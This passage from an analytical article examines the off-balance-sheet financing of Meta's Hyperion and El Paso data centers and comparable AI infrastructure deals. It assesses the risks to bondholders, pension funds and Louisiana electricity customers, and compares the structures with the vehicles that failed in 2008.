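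One reason for such worry, according to Capacity, is that the bonds run for more than 20 years while the processors in the buildings last three to five. The article's description of 25-year debt on five-year assets overstates the problem, because the bonds at Hyperion and El Paso pay for buildings and long-lived equipment, not processors. The four-year leases are a better example of a mismatch with the long-term debt.

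### Data centers leased to Oracle

Several other technology companies have, like Meta, had SPVs borrow for their data centers or chips. But lenders competed for the Hyperion debt because Meta guaranteed the campus's value, and public accounts of the deals below mention no similar guarantee.

In Washtenaw County, Michigan, the developer Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone formed an SPV to build a 974-megawatt campus for Oracle. KBRA (2026) gave the SPV's proposed $14 billion of notes a preliminary rating of BBB. Oracle's cloud subsidiary has leased all four buildings, and Oracle Corporation guarantees the leases. This resembles Meta's promise to cover its subsidiary's rent at Hyperion. But a rent guarantee ends with the lease, and lenders who are still owed money then depend on the next tenant or the sale of the buildings.

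The size and capacity are close to El Paso's, and KBRA rated both. It gave El Paso's bonds AA-, five notches higher. Most of that difference probably reflects the tenant. S&P had cut Oracle to BBB-, one notch above junk, by the time El Paso's bonds went on sale.

Meta and Oracle both borrow directly and both use SPVs, though Capacity presents them as opposites. It describes Oracle as borrowing openly, with about $43 billion raised in its 2026 fiscal year, and Meta as sending "the large majority" of its AI infrastructure spending through SPVs. The Michigan notes show that SPVs also borrow against Oracle's promises. Meta had sold $55 billion of its own bonds since October 2025, more than the roughly $40 billion that the two SPVs borrowed, and had paid for much of its spending out of its ordinary cash flow.

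### xAI's chips

xAI's SPV owns processors instead of buildings. It borrows to buy Nvidia chips, which secure the debt, and rents them to xAI. This is part of the $20 billion financing that City AM mentioned alongside Hyperion. Capacity's point about short-lived assets applies much better here, since a five-year-old processor may be worth little and lenders need most of their money back before then. Meta promised to pay if the Hyperion property lost its value, whereas lenders to the xAI vehicle have to judge for themselves the chips' resale value and xAI's ability to keep paying rent.

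Borrowers can improve such a deal by getting a stronger company to back it. 赵 reports that Anthropic, the AI developer, completed a $35 billion financing in June 2026 that relied on chip leases and a guarantee from the chip company Broadcom. Similarly, in November 2026 CoreWeave, a cloud provider with a junk rating, was preparing a $4.5 billion loan backed by a long-term contract with Meta. The loan is for buying Nvidia processors that will run work for Meta, and those chips also secure it. The yield discussed in early talks was 7% to 7.5%, compared with 18% on CoreWeave's own bonds, according to *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Bloomberg for the loan terms.

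In one respect, that loan is more like Hyperion than xAI's deal is, because its lenders are relying mainly on Meta. But Meta has promised to pay for a service, not to cover a fall in the chips' value.

### CleanSpark

A developer with a weak credit rating can struggle to borrow even when Meta is the customer. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner developing a data center for Meta, had to offer bond investors big concessions to get its financing in September 2026, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. The article cites the deal as an example of bond markets getting tough on lower-rated borrowers.

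Meta runs the construction itself at Hyperion and El Paso. Here CleanSpark is the developer, so its lenders have to consider whether a much weaker company can finish the building and deliver it to Meta. A tenant's good credit does little to reduce that risk if the tenant owes no rent until the building is ready.

### Is Hyperion a template?

The Information reported that Hyperion was seen as a model for other cash-rich technology companies that want to spend heavily on AI without hurting their credit ratings. Quartz (2026) described El Paso as following the same template.

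Meta's accounting for Hyperion may not be repeatable, because it rests on a judgment that its auditor, EY, singled out as especially hard to audit. If IFR is right that this was a borderline call, another company with slightly different contracts, or another auditor, might reach the opposite conclusion, so companies could not count on getting the same treatment.

The El Paso deal is evidence that the structure can be repeated. Meta announced it six months after EY's notice became public and five months after Moody's criticized the first deal, and kept all the features that critics had questioned. Meta's third-quarter report listed guarantees to two data center ventures, which suggests that Meta consolidates neither. BlackRock's funds and the buyers of $12.55 billion of bonds were evidently willing to go ahead too, although the accounting matters much less to them than to Meta.

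This evidence is limited because the same company made both judgments and has the same auditor, EY. Quarterly reports are also unaudited. EY will first give an opinion on accounts that include El Paso in Meta's annual report for 2026, due early in 2027. If EY objected to the accounting treatment of one venture, the treatment of the other would also be in doubt, since their public terms are nearly identical.

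Even then, the bonds might stay off Meta's balance sheet, because at El Paso, too, the borrower is a part-owner of the venture, not the venture itself. The objection therefore overstates how much the structure depends on EY's judgment about the venture.

Other companies can borrow through SPVs without facing the same accounting judgment. A tenant that owns no part of its landlord, doesn't manage the construction and doesn't guarantee the property's value has a much simpler case for leaving the landlord's debt out of its accounts. Oracle seems to be in roughly that position in Michigan, based on KBRA's description. The judgment is difficult for Meta because it wanted both short leases and a highly rated bond. Its guarantee made that combination possible, but also gave it more exposure to the venture than an ordinary tenant has.

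Few companies could copy that combination. A guarantee worth $13 billion or $28 billion reassures lenders only if they are confident that the guarantor could pay it in a slump. Oracle, rated BBB-, could sign the same contracts but would not get an A+ rating for them. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet could copy the combination, but they can also borrow cheaply in their own names. Like Meta, they would have to decide whether lower reported debt and the right to leave are worth an extra percentage point or more of interest.

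Meta doesn't use the structure for everything. It alone will own the expansion of Hyperion to 5 gigawatts, outside the venture with Blue Owl, according to 财联社's *贝莱德拟发逾120亿美元债券 为Meta得州数据中心提供融资* (2026). It may still do more deals like El Paso. 李 reported in July 2026 that Meta's executives had told bankers and fund managers the company might need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars, and that Meta was discussing further financing with Blackstone and others. Bankers were telling clients at the time not to expect borrowing costs to fall much soon.

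## Who else carries risk from the deal?

Electricity customers in Louisiana carry risk from the deal without having chosen to take part in it, unlike Meta, Blue Owl's funds and the institutions that bought the bonds. The customers' utility is building power plants for a campus that Meta can leave in 2033. Savers also own some of the debt through bond funds, probably without knowing it.

### Electricity customers

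On August 20, 2025, the Louisiana Public Service Commission allowed Entergy Louisiana to build three gas plants for Hyperion, originally estimated to cost $3.2 billion. The plants should last 30 years, but Laidley, the company that owns the campus, has agreed to buy power for only 15, with options to extend. Laidley's minimum monthly payments should cover the plants' yearly costs during those 15 years. If Entergy spreads the $3.2 billion evenly over 30 years, it will still have about $1.6 billion to recover when the contract ends.

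That risk existed before Blue Owl became involved. On January 14, 2026, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists asked the commission to investigate whether the new ownership had made it worse. Their lawyer, Miller, pointed out that Laidley alone had signed the power contract and that Meta had guaranteed Laidley's obligations as its parent company. She argued that the guarantee might no longer be enforceable because Meta now has only a minority interest in Laidley. She also argued that Meta's right to leave after four years of rent undermined the 15-year contract.

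Beignet Investor was registered on the day of the vote, which Miller took as a sign that Meta and Blue Owl had been planning the change while the commission was still studying the old arrangement. She wanted the commission to subpoena the financing agreements, find out whether anyone had misled it, and review whether Entergy had acted prudently.

Entergy replied at a hearing on February 25, according to a transcript from the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2026). Entergy vice president Larry Hand said under oath that Laidley would owe payments for 15 years whatever Meta did with its leases. Entergy's lawyer said that nothing in the guarantee's text required Meta to be Laidley's parent, and that Meta would still have to pay if Laidley ceased to exist. Hand said he had learned about Blue Owl from the news.

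But Hand confirmed one of Miller's main points, that the existing guarantee covered only Laidley's payments toward construction, not the power contract. Before the power contract takes effect, which Entergy expected to happen in December 2026, Meta has to provide another, larger guarantee. Hand said the campus will get no electricity if Meta fails to provide it, which gives Meta a strong reason to comply.

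The Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from February 25, 2026 Open Session* (2026) list no speakers from Meta. The commission's staff opposed an investigation, calling the motion a late request to rehear the case and finding no new evidence. A staff lawyer said a New York law firm had confirmed that the guarantee was enforceable, but acknowledged that the firm's opinion wasn't in the case record. Miller objected that Entergy had shown the opinion to the staff but not to the other parties. The commission declined to act on the motion, though it can reopen the matter if new information emerges.

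Entergy had the better argument about ownership, because a guarantee doesn't normally lapse when the guarantor sells part of the company it guaranteed. If Meta left in 2033 and Laidley found no new tenant, Laidley would still owe Entergy minimum charges for about eight years, and the second guarantee should let Entergy collect them from Meta. Leaving could therefore cost Meta more than its payment for the campus's lost value.

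Customers have more reason to worry about the size of the guarantee, which is capped at a confidential amount. The commission's consultant, Lane Sisung, said that "none of the risk is on ratepayers". Hand accepted only that Entergy would be responsible if it failed to manage the agreements prudently. If Entergy managed them prudently and the guarantee still fell short, the company could ask the commission to let it charge customers for the difference.

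Catherine Kunkel, an energy consultant who testified for the two groups, asked whether Entergy or the bondholders would have first claim on the money if Meta left. The ownership structure favors Entergy, which has a claim on Laidley itself, while the bondholders lent to a company two levels above it. But any payment under the guarantee of the campus's value would go to the venture, not to Laidley, so Entergy might not be able to claim it.

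Even if Meta stays, all of Entergy's customers will together pay more than half a billion dollars for transmission built solely for the campus, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*. They should also benefit. At the hearing, one commissioner cited testimony that Meta's payments could save other customers up to 10% on items such as hurricane recovery costs. Entergy also argues that the plants could serve everyone after 15 years, as it retires older ones, Richland Today reports.

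That argument is less convincing for the much larger campus Meta now plans. Entergy has asked to build seven more gas generators and three battery projects for it, according to Business Report's *Meta prevails as Louisiana regulators block disclosure of data center expansion records*. Kunkel had warned that other customers could not absorb so much extra capacity if Meta left.

The two groups won a judge's order for Meta's records on the expansion, including its forecasts of jobs and power demand. Meta argued that the records were irrelevant and could reveal proprietary information. WRKF's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling that would force Meta to turn over key* (2026) reports that the commission overturned the order in August 2026. The Alliance says the project involves an estimated $13 billion of transmission. Meta alone will own the expansion, so this larger risk to customers has little to do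 with Blue Owl or the bonds.

### Savers and pension funds

Funds run by T. Rowe Price, Fidelity and Invesco are among the holders of Hyperion bonds, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy. A company that manages retirement savings also bought some. Pension funds may also have money in the deal's equity, whose investors would take losses before the bondholders. The Alliance lists pension funds for California's teachers and New York State's public employees among the investors in a Blue Owl fund that it links to Beignet Investor, though it says the exact ownership is unclear.

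Meta guarantees the campus's value only for the first 16 years of operations, until about mid-2045, but the last bond payment is due in May 2049. Beignet Investor should have repaid most of the debt by the time the guarantee ends. The table shows what bondholders would still be owed on each date when Meta could leave, based on the level-payment schedule from earlier.

| Middle of | Total debt (billions of dollars) | Owed on an original $1,000 |
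|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 24.2 | $887 |
| 2037 | 20.3 | $742 |
| 2041 | 15.1 | $554 |
| 2045 | 8.5 | $312 |

Meta's rent if it renews in 2045, or its guarantee if it leaves, should cover nearly all of the remaining debt, though a lot could depend on how the private agreements define the end of the 16 years. Even without the guarantee, the bondholders would get their money back if they had first claim on the campus and it sold for about a third of what it cost to build.

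The actual repayment schedule may leave more debt until the end. If Beignet Investor's payments begin at the $2.20 billion a year estimated earlier, they will have to rise by about 1.6% a year to clear the debt by 2049, and $10.0 billion would remain in mid-2045. Meta's rent would presumably rise as well, so its last four years of rent would still cover most of that remaining debt.

Bondholders could lose more if Meta left in 2033, even with the guarantee in force, because Meta's payment depends on an appraisal, not the sale price. In the earlier example, an appraiser values the campus at $20 billion, but the best offer is $14 billion. Meta pays $5 billion, so the venture has $19 billion to repay $24.2 billion of debt. Unless the venture can wait for a better offer, Blue Owl's funds lose their remaining investment and the bondholders lose $5.2 billion, about a fifth of what they are owed.

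This would be a serious loss for Pimco, but most savers would hardly notice it. A fund with 0.5% of its assets in these bonds would lose about 0.1% of its value. Some funds have already had smaller losses on paper because the bonds' price fell. A bond that cost $1,100 in October 2025 was worth about $960 the following July, about 13% less.

### Chips that wear out before the debt

Capacity describes a mismatch between long-term bonds and short-lived processors. This doesn't directly cost Hyperion's bondholders anything, because they didn't pay for the chips. But the buildings are useful to Meta only if it keeps buying new chips to put in them.

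If each set of processors and related equipment lasts five years, Meta will need four sets between 2029 and 2049. Bloomberg's figures for the enlarged campus imply that this equipment costs about $40 billion per gigawatt, or roughly $80 billion for the capacity the bonds finance. Meta's rent for four years is only $12.3 billion, so the bondholders mainly need Meta to keep judging the site worth tens of billions of dollars of new equipment. If Meta stops, they will depend on the guarantee and the campus's value.

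The chips may last longer than the three to five years that Capacity assumes. Britzman told City AM that cloud companies still have customers for six-year-old Nvidia A100 chips. This is encouraging for chip owners, but demand was very strong at the time, and old chips would probably be the first to sit idle in a slump.

Lenders who finance chips directly try to get their money back quickly. The debt on xAI's processors has an average life of 2.5 years, according to the article by Wirz that Miller attached to her motion. Hyperion's debt has an average life of about 16 years on the level-payment schedule. Such a long loan is reasonable for land, buildings and a large power connection, which should keep some value through several generations of chips. Cooling and electrical equipment designed in 2025 is less certain to do so.

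### Is this like 2008?

In The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), Sa-Pyung Sean Shin uses Hyperion as an example of how people in the AI boom have forgotten a lesson of the 2008 crisis about moving risks off balance sheets. Before that crisis, banks set up vehicles that borrowed for short periods to buy long-term assets, including mortgage-backed securities. When lenders refused to renew the loans in 2007, many of the vehicles couldn't repay them. That December, Citigroup took seven vehicles with $49 billion of assets onto its own balance sheet.

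| | Typical vehicle that failed | Beignet Investor |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity of funding | Much of it due within months | Repaid in stages until 2049 |
| Layers | Securities backed by many loans, sometimes repackaged more than once | Three companies between the tenant and the bondholders |
| Guarantees | Often partial or only implied | Written and capped, from Meta |
| Disclosure | Investors often couldn't trace the underlying loans | One known campus and tenant, but private contracts |

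The most important difference is in the funding. Lenders to the failed vehicles could demand their money within months, which forced the vehicles to sell assets when prices were falling. Beignet Investor's bondholders can't demand early repayment just because they are nervous. They can sell their bonds, which lowers the bonds' price but takes no cash out of the project.

Hyperion is also simpler than its ownership chart suggests. Each company in the chain has an interest in the same campus, so an investor needs to understand only one property and one tenant. In 2008, by contrast, some investors owned securities backed by other securities, which in turn depended on thousands of mortgages, so it was hard to work out who would bear the losses.

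The comparison is more worrying for guarantees. Insurers such as AIG had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities, and many of those promises came due at once. A single slump in AI could likewise trigger Meta's guarantees for both Hyperion and El Paso, which have a combined maximum of $41.4 billion. Meta is far better able to pay than AIG was, but bondholders at both sites depend on the same company.

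Disclosure is better than in 2008, though incomplete. Meta publishes its maximum loss, and anyone can find out who the tenant is. But outsiders can't read the leases or the conditions on the guarantee, and they can't easily add up similar deals across the industry.

Wang and Chen (2026) also note in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that the AI boom, unlike a housing bubble, hasn't involved broad household borrowing. Families wouldn't lose their homes if Hyperion failed. Wang and Chen still think the amount of capital in the boom, and its concentration in a few companies, could matter for financial stability.

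### Could the losses spread?

*Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a paper by officials at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, calls deals of this kind "shadow borrowing". According to the paper, the deals tie large technology companies more closely to insurers and private credit funds, while banks provide credit lines to the vehicles. It suggests that trouble could spread if a vehicle struggles to refinance its debt, private lenders pull back in a downturn, or guarantees come due.

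Beignet Investor has already borrowed all the money and plans to repay it gradually, so refinancing isn't a problem for it. If private lenders pulled back, that would mainly affect companies trying to finance the next data center. Hyperion is connected to the wider market mainly through Meta's guarantees, because Meta would probably have to make a large payment when its own bonds were also losing value. Many funds own both Beignet's debt and Meta's bonds.

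Banks could suffer indirect losses. The FSB, an international body that monitors financial risks, reports that banks' direct exposure to private credit funds comes mostly from credit lines. If funds like Blue Owl's drew on those lines to cover losses or repay investors, banks would lend more just as the funds became riskier.

The Alliance goes further and warns that trouble at Blue Owl could spread through the financial system. In early 2026 the firm sold $1.4 billion of assets to repay investors who wanted to leave certain funds. The sale is a sign of strain, but Hyperion doesn't depend on Blue Owl raising new money, because the bonds and the funds' initial investment already cover the venture's planned costs. A forced sale of the funds' stake wouldn't make the bonds due.

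In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, another group of BIS economists, consider the boom's risks to financial stability moderate, but think the boom can last only if AI companies meet high earnings expectations. Central Banking's *Private credit to play bigger role in AI boom* reports that they see hidden leverage as a reason the risks could be greater than they appear.

Britzman argues that these deals are small compared with the companies' cash flows. That is correct for Hyperion, where equal payments on the bonds would total about $2.5 billion a year. But the four companies he was describing planned to spend more than $600 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, out of nearly $700 billion in operating cash flow, which would leave less than $100 billion for everything else.

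Capacity cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that technology companies and their partners may need up to $800 billion of private credit for deals tied to specific assets by 2028. If all that debt required payments at the same rate as Hyperion's, they would total about $73 billion a year. The comparison with cash flow is therefore much less reassuring for the whole industry than for one deal, though a shortfall doesn't necessarily follow, because other companies would owe part of the total and cash flows may grow.

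For ordinary savers, the larger exposure is debt on AI and data center companies' own balance sheets. J.P. Morgan calculates that these companies make up 14.5% of its investment-grade bond index, or about $1.5 trillion, according to City AM. Beignet Investor's debt equals less than 2% of that amount.
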